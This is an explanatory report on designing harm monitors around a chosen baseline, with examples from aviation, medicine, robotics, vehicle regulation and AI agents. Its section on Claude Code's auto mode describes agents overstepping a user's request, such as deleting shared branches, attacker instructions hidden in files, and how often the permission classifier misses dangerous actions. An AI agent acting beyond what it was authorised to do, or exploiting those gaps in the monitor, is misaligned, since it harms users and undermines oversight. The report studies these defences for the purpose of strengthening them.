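
The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control to stop US fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) describes the F-16 version. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a single escape manoeuvre, rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

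The F-16 can pull harder than 5 g, but the designers allowed for a pilot who had already passed out from high g-forces. They also tested how late the system should act. Pilots rarely considered an activation a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before impact.

Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply, so they need more than one escape route. Suppose a light aircraft flies at 50 metres per second towards a long ridge that rises 100 metres above it. If it climbs at 4 metres per second, it needs 25 seconds to clear the ridge, so a system that can only make the aircraft climb must act 1,250 metres away. A turn with the wings banked at 40 degrees has a radius of about 304 metres. Ignoring wind and the time needed to bank, a system that can also turn the aircraft could act as late as just over 304 metres from the ridge. Adding escape routes brings the calculation closer to the true best available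 course, which delays the trigger and reduces false alarms.

Gahan tested a version with five escape paths on a Learjet, recalculating them up to 12.5 times a second. The system acted only when it predicted a collision on all five paths, and then chose the path with the longest time until impact. Its path predictions were less accurate than the test criteria required. But at the fastest update rate the aircraft cleared the digital terrain in every case tested, with a 200-foot buffer, and the system showed no tendency towards nuisance activations.

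#### Why avoiding the collision comes last

US Air Force ground-collision systems have three main requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid ground collision. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an effort to build open-source versions, explains why avoiding collision comes last. If the system can't verify its orientation readings, a recovery maneuver could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground, so the system switches itself off. If it interrupts pilots too often, they will switch it off and lose its protection.

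This order trades some missed harms for fewer dangerous or unnecessary interventions. In 1996, a US Air Force C-130 transport, which had no such system, hit a mountain in Wyoming, killing all nine people aboard. According to Gahan, the plane would have cleared the ridge if, 30 seconds before the crash, the crew had raised the nose another 3.3 degrees. A regret monitor could have raised an alarm at that point, because such a small correction would have prevented the crash. A recoverability monitor would have waited, since the crew still had an easy way out. Waiting is reasonable if the monitor will fly the escape itself, but a crew that depends on warnings needs the earlier alarm.

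#### The record of saves

Gahan reports that the F-16 system saved seven aircraft and eight lives from 2014 to 2018. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 count of eleven pilots saved. The US military also fitted the system to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it. Technicians were still servicing the F-16 version in March 2026, so the total may have risen since 2021 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

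These figures are more convincing than most claims about prevented harm because the system acts so late that a pilot would have had little chance of recovering alone. The FAA VAIL Project also reports that the F-16 had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years after the system's introduction. However, save counts don't measure nuisance activations, and these come from an aircraft with exceptional climbing ability.

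### Why the light-aircraft version interrupted so many flights

In a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hook and colleagues evaluated a version NASA had developed for light aircraft. They took position reports from Cessna 172s flying near Van Nuys airport in California, reconstructed the flights and calculated when the system would have intervened. The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours from January to April 2021. The system would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour, and 34.05% of segments had at least one activation.

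The study describes all these activations as unrequired, which slightly overstates the problem. The 34.05% includes every segment with an activation, even though the investigators judged some activations justified, such as several on a flight where a pilot was practising emergency landings. Errors in the position data caused others; in fewer than 1% of segments, the recorded altitude suddenly dropped to almost zero.

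Most of the activations occurred near runways. A landing aircraft flies towards the ground on purpose, but the monitor defines failure as coming too close to terrain. To avoid this problem, the NASA system switches itself off inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In March 2021, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the rest happened just outside the rectangles, especially when student pilots were practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again. The system did not suppress activations when pilots landed away from recorded runways.

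These false alarms came from treating a normal landing as a failure. The choice of baseline wasn't the cause, since the system correctly calculated that the aircraft was running out of ways to stay clear of the terrain. On a fighter, the system can take lowered landing gear as a sign that the pilot intends to land, but most Cessna 172s have fixed gear, which is always down.

Limited aircraft performance adds to the problem. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, explain that a hard pull-up lets a fighter get closer to the terrain before the system has to act. Autopilots certified for light aircraft generally stay below 2 g, so the system must start earlier, when a pilot may still be flying normally. Turning escapes partly compensate, but in simulations, Hook and colleagues found that most activations left a comfortable gap between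 the aircraft and the terrain, which suggests the system could often have waited longer.

In the same simulations, which covered over 60,000 randomly generated situations, the system prevented a collision 98.45% of the time. Many of the failures involved aircraft flying barely fast enough to stay in the air over very steep ground. The system was good at avoiding crashes but poor at staying out of the way, even though its requirements ranked staying out of the way higher.

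LeClair and colleagues got a more favourable result when they flew a related version of the NASA software for 61.3 hours and reported few nuisance activations. They propose a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours for cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain, and one per ten hours for continuous flight at much lower heights. Their tests were far too short to check the stricter limit. Even if no nuisance activations had occurred in 61.3 hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 20 hours. The replayed flights provide much more data, but their bank angles were estimated from position reports and the wind was ignored. A convincing test would need as much data as the replays provide and the kind of measurements made on the test flights.

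### Treatments that close off recovery

In medicine, the equivalent of a negative safety value is a dead end, a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Fatemi and colleagues (2021) studied dead ends in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, using intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One neural network estimates the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve, and another estimates the highest probability of recovery. They argue that if a treatment leads to a dead end with probability λ, a treatment policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

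An alarm raised after a patient has reached a dead end is too late to help, so the monitor needs to judge each treatment by the options it leaves open. It also needs good evidence about treatments that doctors rarely try, because patients whom a hospital usually stops treating can look doomed in the records, as in the earlier intensive-care example.

A monitor can also miss harm that builds gradually. Suppose a patient with an infection has a 20% risk of death if antibiotics start now, and every hour of delay adds 4 percentage points. A recoverability monitor with a cap of 50% raises an alarm only in the eighth hour, because the risk after seven hours is still 48%. A regret monitor with a margin of 10 points misses the delay if it judges each hour separately, because each adds only 4 points. If it adds up the regret since the antibiotics were first due, it raises an alarm in the third hour.

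#### Checking orders against guidelines

Doctors rarely know the best available treatment for certain, so many tools use a clinical guideline instead. Such a tool compares an order with the recommended care and raises an alarm if they differ enough. This can catch omissions, such as a missing test. But the guideline describes what suits most patients, and a doctor may have a good reason to depart from it, such as an allergy missing from the tool's data. Like any monitor, the tool also can't flag an order that matches its baseline, even if the guideline is harmful.

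AI Consult, a tool built by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, works in a similar way. It uses a language model to review a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit, and shows green, yellow or red depending on the severity of any concerns. The three colours act as two margins, because only red requires the clinician to read the advice. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed a sample of visits.

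That is good evidence that the tool brought care closer to what the reviewers considered correct. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared, which is unsurprising because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. A regret monitor can reduce departures from good care without measurably changing injuries, so an evaluation should report both.

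### Giving software agents no more than the task needs

For software agents, a common version of the best available course is least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay one supplier's invoice. The agent needs to read the email that contains the invoice and make one payment to that supplier. If it requests access to the whole mailbox and permission to pay anyone, the monitor flags the extra permissions.

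Like other regret comparisons, this one flags too much if it allows no margin. The agent may have to search the mailbox to find the invoice, and may discover halfway through that it also needs the supplier's contract. A monitor that fixed the list of permissions at the start would flag both steps. The monitor could instead allow extra permissions that are easy to revoke and can do little damage, such as reading one more folder, and keep a strict limit on payments and deletions.

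False-alarm rates for single steps can make such a monitor look better than it is. If 2% of harmless steps trigger an alarm, and the errors are independent, the monitor interrupts 18% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64% of harmless 50-step tasks. At SafePred's rate of 4.5%, it would interrupt about 37% of harmless ten-step tasks. Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which would lower these figures, so designers should measure the false-alarm rate per completed task.

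Least privilege also misses harm that requires no extra permissions. An agent that pays the right amount to a fraudster's account may use exactly the permissions the task requires. To catch this, the monitor would need to compare the payment details, such as the account number, with what the user intended.

A recoverability monitor for agents checks whether someone could still undo an action. It lets the agent move files to a recycle bin but stops it from erasing them permanently. This avoids many needless interruptions but leaves a gap, which *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a small example. A system has two states, 0 and 1, and can move to either at any time. Its task is to reach state 1 eventually. If it stays in state 0 forever, it never completes the task, even though success is always one move away.

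Likewise, an agent that has wrongly binned a company's accounts can always restore them tomorrow, so the monitor detects no irreversible harm today. If the bin empties itself after 30 days, the monitor raises its first alarm when the files are about to disappear. If the bin never empties, the monitor raises no alarm, even though the staff can't find their accounts. In their setting, So and colleagues solve this problem by adding a timer that requires success within a fixed number of steps. A monitor can similarly set a repair deadline for every recoverable loss, such as one working day for missing accounts, and raise an alarm while there is still time to meet it.

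## Comparing with what a competent human would do

What a competent human would do usually falls between the best available action, which may be better than anyone could manage in practice, and inaction, which may be dangerous. This is the case in the fallen-tree example. People also judge one another by what a competent person would do, so an operator can fairly easily explain an alarm based on that standard.

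"What a human would do" can mean what people did in similar situations, as recorded in demonstrations. It can also mean what someone with enough skill and attention would do, as predicted by a model of a competent person, or what this user would have approved if asked.

Suppose a user tells a software agent to tidy up a project folder, and the agent proposes to delete the old log files. A monitor based on recorded human demonstrations raises no alarm, because most people in the recordings deleted their old logs. A competent engineer would have checked for a backup first. This user would have refused the deletion because they need the logs for an audit next week.

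| Human reference | How the monitor computes it | Harm it misses | False alarms it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations | Distance from past human actions, or their predicted outcomes | Harm that people commonly cause | Safe actions that few people have tried |
| Model of a competent person | Forecast with a simulated driver, doctor or engineer in charge | Harm that a faster machine could have avoided | Ordinary actions, if the model is better than any real person |
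| This user's approval | Inference from instructions and settings | Harm that the user asked for | Steps the user would accept but never mentioned |

### Why distance from demonstrations is not harm

The simplest monitor of this kind represents each situation and action as a list of numbers and measures the distance to the nearest recorded example. Another version estimates the probability *p* that a person would take the action in that situation and uses −log *p* as the score, so less likely actions score higher.

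Suppose 1,000 recorded drivers approached a crossing where a parked van hid the pavement. 900 kept going at 50 km/h, 99 slowed to 40 and one slowed to 15. If each action's score is the negative natural logarithm of its frequency, the three actions score 0.1, 2.3 and 6.9. A monitor with a threshold of 5 raises an alarm only for slowing to 15, which is probably the safest action for anyone stepping out from behind the van. It misses the danger of driving past at 50 because most drivers did that.

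The score can't tell these cases apart because it contains no information about injuries. To use the demonstrations as a baseline, the monitor has to forecast the outcomes of the human actions too. If *p*(*h*) is the probability that a person takes action *h*, and J is again the expected loss, the alarm rule is

J(s, a) − Σ *p*(*h*) J(s, *h*) > *m*

This removes the false alarm about slowing down. It still misses the danger of driving at 50, because most drivers in the baseline also drive at 50.

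Distance is still useful as a warning that the monitor's forecasts may be unreliable, since a world model trained on ordinary driving was trained on few examples of unusual manoeuvres. A high distance score is a good reason to slow down or ask for help, but it doesn't show that the action is harmful.

### A limit on how far human-like choices can go wrong

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers shows that staying close to human behaviour does provide one guarantee. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem using an agent told to make money on the stock market. An agent that simply maximises its winnings may cause a market crash, because its goal doesn't penalise one. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions a person might take by how well they score on the goal, and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*.

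Let γ(a) be the probability that a person would take action *a*, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains, so its probability of choosing any action, Q(a), is at most γ(a)/*q*. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of human behaviour, even though nobody has told the agent what the cost is.

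Suppose one human trading plan in 100,000 would cause a crash that costs $1 billion, and the other plans have no hidden cost. The expected cost of a human plan is then $10,000. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is at most one in 1,000, so its expected cost is at most $1 million. An agent that always took the highest-scoring plan might cause a crash every time.

The guarantee is much weaker against harms that people cause often. If human drivers injure 15 people per 1,000 situations, an agent with *q* = 0.1 could injure up to 150. The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes a separate choice at every step, because the factors multiply. Three choices with *q* = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is among people. Choosing one complete plan from the top tenth keeps the factor at 10.

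A monitor can't check this guarantee by looking at a single action, because the bound depends on how the agent chose it. The designer has to check the selection method instead. Many agents draw several proposals from a model and take the one that scores best. With ten proposals, the chance that a particular action appears is at most ten times its usual probability, so the bound is the same as for *q* = 0.1. But the model must accurately estimate how likely humans are to take rare actions. If it assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a plan that humans would choose one time in 100,000, the real limit is 100 times higher than the designer thinks.

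### Robots compared with their own successful runs

Many robots learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. A monitor can then use the robot's successful runs as its reference for normal work. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that does this without needing examples of failure.

FIPER computes two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A neural network learns to copy the output of a second, random network on observations from successful runs, and it copies less accurately when new observations differ from those. The second measures the uncertainty in the robot's next movements. FIPER samples many possible movements and calculates their entropy, which is low if they form a few tight clusters and high if they are scattered. If the robot could pass an obstacle on either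 side, the samples form two clusters, so having a choice doesn't by itself raise the score much. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high.

The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to limit the error rate on new ones. In the simplest version, the designer records the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 46th lowest. The highest score in a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is 5/51, or just under 10%. With only ten runs, the false alarm rate can't be limited to less than 1/11, or about 9%, even if the threshold is set at the highest recorded score.

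Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 50 calibration runs each, and on two real-robot tasks, with ten each. The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. The figures in the table are averages over all five tasks.

| Method | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, separate threshold for each time step | 92% | 35% |
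| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| FIPER, alarm if either score is high | 100% | 95% |
| Distance from successful runs only | 99% | 76% |

The monitor in the last row treats novelty as failure. It catches nearly every failure, but mostly because it flags nearly everything. Requiring both signs of trouble removes many of the false alarms.

Even so, a monitor that stops a third of successful runs would be hard to use in most workplaces. The conformal band stops fewer of them, but it misses more failures and warns later, after 47% of the maximum run time instead of 30%. Its false alarm rate still averaged 16% across settings meant to cap it at between 1% and 10%. Römer and colleagues explain that the guaranteed limit applies only under familiar conditions, whereas many test runs used altered objects or starting positions.

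*SAFE* (2025) covers robots that follow written instructions across many tasks. Its detector reads the internal activations of the robot's control model and learns from both successes and failures, but it too sets its threshold using successful runs. *SAFE* measures how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. On tasks absent from training, the better version of the detector reached 78% in simulation but only 64% on a real robot. It reached 87% on real-robot tasks included in training. The false alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit in three of five benchmarks. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this detector and tries to keep it reliable when conditions change after calibration.

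All these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt anyone. Dropping a carrot counts as a failure even though it harms nobody, and a run in which the robot bruises someone's hand but finishes the job counts as a success. A designer who wants a harm monitor should calibrate it on runs that caused no damage or injury, and test it on runs that caused harm.

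### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have chosen a competent human driver as the baseline for automated vehicles. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where many countries agree on vehicle rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a working party agreed in January 2026 that these systems must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable risk. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

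The full forum adopted the rules in June 2026. UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. It was therefore still a draft in early December 2026 and can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

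The standard applies to vehicle approval. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, manufacturers must support their safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. They must also keep monitoring and reporting on vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists similar requirements in a parallel global technical regulation.

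None of this is a runtime monitor that compares each manoeuvre with a human driver's before the vehicle carries it out. A vehicle that is much safer than people overall could meet the standard but occasionally do something no careful driver would.

The phrase also leaves a lot to interpretation. A British proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard. It allows approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour. For a reference driver, an engineer might simulate a person with a set reaction time and braking strength. For a behavioural approach, the engineer might check that the vehicle does what careful drivers do, such as leaving a safe gap.

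A designer could use a reference driver at runtime as well, but the results depend heavily on the driver's assumed skill. Suppose an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 20 metres per second. The reference driver takes one second to react, covering 20 metres, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and hits the obstacle at about 6.3 metres per second. An automated vehicle with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds could stop in about 37 metres.

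If the vehicle's planner hesitates and the vehicle is on course to hit the obstacle at 6 metres per second, a monitor using this baseline raises no alarm, because a competent human would have done slightly worse. An operator who knew that the vehicle could have stopped would probably call this a missed harm. The designer can avoid such misses by giving the reference driver the vehicle's own reaction time, or by adding the best available course as a second baseline.

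### When decision support makes an expert worse

In medicine, the human reference can be the same doctor working without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, uses this baseline for a system that narrows the possible answers. For example, it might reduce 16 possible diagnoses to three, from which the doctor must choose. The system causes harm in a case if the doctor would have been right alone but is wrong when using it.

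Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same doctor and patient, so measuring this harm requires an assumption. The stronger of the two that Straitouri and colleagues consider, counterfactual monotonicity, is that shortening the list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one if the correct answer is still on it. Harm can then occur only when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist leaves out the correct answer. A hospital can count such cases from records of unaided diagnoses, without exposing any patient to the system. But it can't test the assumption, which concerns what the same expert would have done with two different lists.

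The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires only that experts do at least as well on average with the shorter list, which an experiment can test. Under this assumption, however, the hospital can calculate only a range for the harm rate, not an exact value. The list may now cause some experts to answer wrongly even when it includes the correct answer, but for each of them it must help another expert. The list can help only experts who would have been wrong without it, so their number limits the additional harm.

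Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. Doctors diagnose 770 correctly on their own, and the shortlist leaves out the correct answer in 15 of these. They get the other 230 wrong, and the shortlist includes the correct answer in 200 of those. Under the stronger assumption, the harm rate is 1.5%. Under the weaker one, it could be from 1.5% to 21.5%. The range was also often wide in Straitouri and colleagues' experiments.

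Under the stronger assumption, conformal risk control, a relative of the method used for the robots, can keep the average harm rate below a chosen limit α. The designer takes *n* past cases with known answers and unaided diagnoses. For each possible length of shortlist, the designer counts the cases, *k*, in which the doctor was right and the list would have left out the correct answer. The designer can then use the shortest lists for which

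(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 199 cases, a limit of 5% allows nine harmful cases and a limit of 1% allows only one. The guarantee assumes that future cases and doctors resemble the past ones. It also applies to the average, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group of patients.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on people identifying objects in noisy photographs, not on doctors. One dataset contained 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. The systems that made people most accurate exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so an operator who insists on very little harm must accept more mistakes overall.

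Like the "no advice" baseline, this one does not count omissions as harm. If a system could have corrected a fatal misdiagnosis but didn't, its measured harm is zero.

### Orders unlike those of other clinicians

Doctors' past orders can also serve as demonstrations. An outlier-based prescribing alert estimates how often clinicians order a drug for patients with similar diagnoses, test results and other medicines, and flags an order that is very unusual. The commercial system MedAware works this way. A rule-based alert instead fires whenever an order breaks a fixed rule, for example by exceeding a maximum dose or combining drugs listed as interacting.

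Rule-based alerts and outlier alerts fail in different ways. Suppose a doctor mistakenly picks a diabetes drug from a menu for a patient without diabetes, because its name resembles that of the drug they wanted. No dose limit or interaction rule applies, but hardly any similar patient has ever received the drug, so the outlier alert catches the error. Now suppose specialists often prescribe two interacting drugs together and check the patient's blood every week. The interaction rule fires every time, but the outlier alert does not, because the combination is common.

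Outlier alerts may therefore interrupt doctors much less often, but a lower alert rate doesn't make them better. Suppose 10,000 orders include 50 dangerous ones. If a rule-based system flags 1,000 orders and catches 30 of the dangerous ones, 3% of its alerts are correct. If an outlier system flags 50 and catches 20, 40% of its alerts are correct, but it misses ten more dangerous orders. The better system depends on how serious those ten are and whether doctors still read the alerts after the first few hundred.

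Outlier alerts also miss harmful habits that colleagues share. If every doctor in a department prescribes opioids for too long, a long prescription looks normal there, and a doctor who stops sooner may trigger the alert. Comparing orders across several hospitals helps if the habit is local, but a widespread habit needs a rule or guideline as the baseline.

### Actions the user would have approved

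Many actions by software agents that would otherwise be dangerous are harmless when the user has asked for them. For example, an engineer may want to delete a database on a test server. A permission classifier therefore checks both what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and by default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, it can read files and edit the current project freely, while a language model checks riskier actions, such as running shell commands. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't see web pages or files the agent has read, since these could contain an attacker's instructions.

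The classifier treats anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier is designed to block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

A fast filter first flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions. Anthropic reports these error rates:

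| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also misses more of the dangerous actions. A false alarm does fairly little harm here, since the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

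In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Consent can also be hard to judge when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent receives its instructions from the first and every task looks as if a user had requested it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

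#### Clicking "approve" is weak evidence of approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many of them probably click without reading. The permissions users have granted may therefore be a poor baseline, even if learning from them seems simpler.

A study of 1,053 paid testers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A monitor trained to imitate these decisions would learn to approve nearly everything. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so decisions about whole plans may be a better record of what people want.

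The study supports using auto mode over clicking through prompts out of habit, but not over careful review. The testers worked on an unfamiliar project, where they had less to lose than on one of their own. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

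Error rates also depend on how clearly the user states the request. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of an earlier version of auto mode, with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%). Some misses occurred because the action never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among actions that did. This is a secondary account, and another language model assigned most of the labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap between 17% and 70% suggests that a designer should test a permission classifier separately on vague requests.

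User approval is also limited as a baseline because users can authorise harm, including harm to other people. A classifier that checked only for consent would let an agent send a colleague's private files to an outside address if the user knowingly asked for it. Auto mode therefore prohibits some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even when the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

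## Estimating the outcome that does not happen

If the delivery vehicle steers past the fallen tree, its operator learns whether anyone got hurt, but never learns what would have happened if the vehicle had stopped. Whichever baseline the designer chooses, the monitor has to estimate the baseline's outcome, and errors in that estimate lead to wrong verdicts.

### How baseline errors become alarm errors

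Let r_a be the true risk under the action and r_b the true risk under the baseline. Let e_a and e_b be the errors in the monitor's estimates, positive when an estimate is too high. The monitor raises an alarm if (r_a + e_a) − (r_b + e_b) exceeds the margin *m*, which is the same as

r_a − r_b > m + e_b − e_a

Overestimating the baseline's risk therefore has the same effect as raising the margin, and underestimating it has the opposite effect. In the fallen-tree example, a competent human driver injures 15 people per 1,000 situations and the margin is 10. With exact forecasts, the monitor flags stopping in the lane but not steering past the tree. Suppose the operator agrees with both results.

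| Estimated injuries under the human reference | Stop in lane (30) | Steer past (20) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (correct) | +15, alarm | +5, no alarm |
| 22 (too high) | +8, **missed harm** | −2, no alarm |
| 8 (too low) | +22, alarm | +12, **false alarm** |

Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, which is a good reason to use the same model for both. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the monitor fails to flag stopping about 24% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 and the monitor fails about 1% of the time. Most of this cancellation is lost if a designer takes the action's risk from a simulator and the baseline's from accident statistics. Even a shared model can't cancel errors that affect only one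 of the estimates, such as a wrong guess about how traffic behind reacts to a stopped vehicle.

### Average risks and individual cases

The net difference requires only two average outcomes, and a randomised trial can supply both. Counterfactual harm requires knowing how often a person would do worse under the action than the same person would under the baseline. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a randomised trial can't reveal this, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Looking at a subgroup, such as women over 70, doesn't help, because it still compares two averages.

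*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half of users click on the old version and half click on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked on the old version from clicking and led everyone else to click. The share of users who stopped clicking because of the change could be anything from 0% to 50%, and a larger test would not narrow that range.

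### What two risks reveal about harm

Although two average risks don't determine the harm, they do limit it. Suppose the action goes wrong with probability *p* and the baseline with probability *q*. Let *h* be the probability that the action goes wrong in a case where the baseline would have gone well. The other three probabilities follow by subtraction:

| | Baseline goes wrong | Baseline goes well | Total |
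|---|---|---|---|
| Action goes wrong | p − h | h | p |
| Action goes well | q − p + h | 1 − q − h | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

No probability can be negative. The top row therefore requires *h* to be between 0 and *p*, and the bottom row requires it to be at least *p* − *q* and at most 1 − *q*. Together,

max(0, p − q) ≤ h ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

These are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Each limit is possible, so nobody can tighten them without further information.

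In the earlier example of two treatments, 20% of patients die on either treatment and 50% die untreated. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the harm is between 0 and 0.2. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, both within that range. A trial of either treatment would show the same two death rates, however many patients took part.

Real trial data can be consistent with a wide range of harm rates. Yan and colleagues cite a lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients given pembrolizumab with chemotherapy had a severe adverse event, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds imply that between 1.4% and 34.2% of patients had a severe event that they would have avoided in the placebo group.

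The width of the range equals the smallest of *p*, *q*, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. If one of the two outcomes is certain, the width is zero and the averages give the exact harm. If bad outcomes are rare, the range is narrow in absolute terms but can still be uninformative. For example, comparing steering past the tree with stopping gives the earlier range of 0 to 20 per 1,000 situations, so stopping might have prevented all of the injuries or none.

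A cautious monitor could raise an alarm whenever the upper limit exceeds the ceiling for harm. Richens and colleagues note that such a monitor never accepts more harm than the operator intended. But it would flag Treatment 1 as well as Treatment 2. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), such worst-case reasoning may fail to recommend any option, especially when there are many treatments. Using the lower limit instead adds nothing, because whenever that limit is above zero, it equals the net difference.

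### Four ways to narrow the range

Measuring more about each case can narrow the limits on harm without new assumptions about cause and effect. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first, treatment lowers the risk of death from 90% to 10%, so the harm is between 0 and 0.1. In the second, it raises the risk from 10% to 30%, so the harm is between 0.2 and 0.3. The overall risks are still 50% and 20%, but averaging the limits across the groups gives a harm between 0.1 and 0.2, so the treatment must harm some patients. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that one well-chosen split into two groups is enough to reach the tightest possible lower limit. Here, that split separates patients for whom treatment is riskier on average from everyone else.

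A simulator can also replay the same random events. The designer draws a set of conditions, such as the road friction and the moment a pedestrian steps out, and simulates both the action and the baseline under those conditions. The harm is the share of these paired runs in which the action goes wrong and the baseline goes well. The evaluators of ACAS X counted induced near-collisions this way.

Starting both runs with the same random seed may not be enough. If stopping makes the simulator draw one extra random number, every later event gets a different number. The simulator should therefore assign each random number to a particular event, such as the third pedestrian stepping out.

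The answer also depends on what the random numbers represent. Suppose a programmer draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each simulated patient, and an untreated patient dies if *u* is below 0.5. Any of these rules gives treated patients a 20% risk of death:

| A treated patient dies if | Harm |
|---|---|
| *u* is below 0.2 | 0 |
| A second, independent number is below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *u* is above 0.8 | 0.2 |

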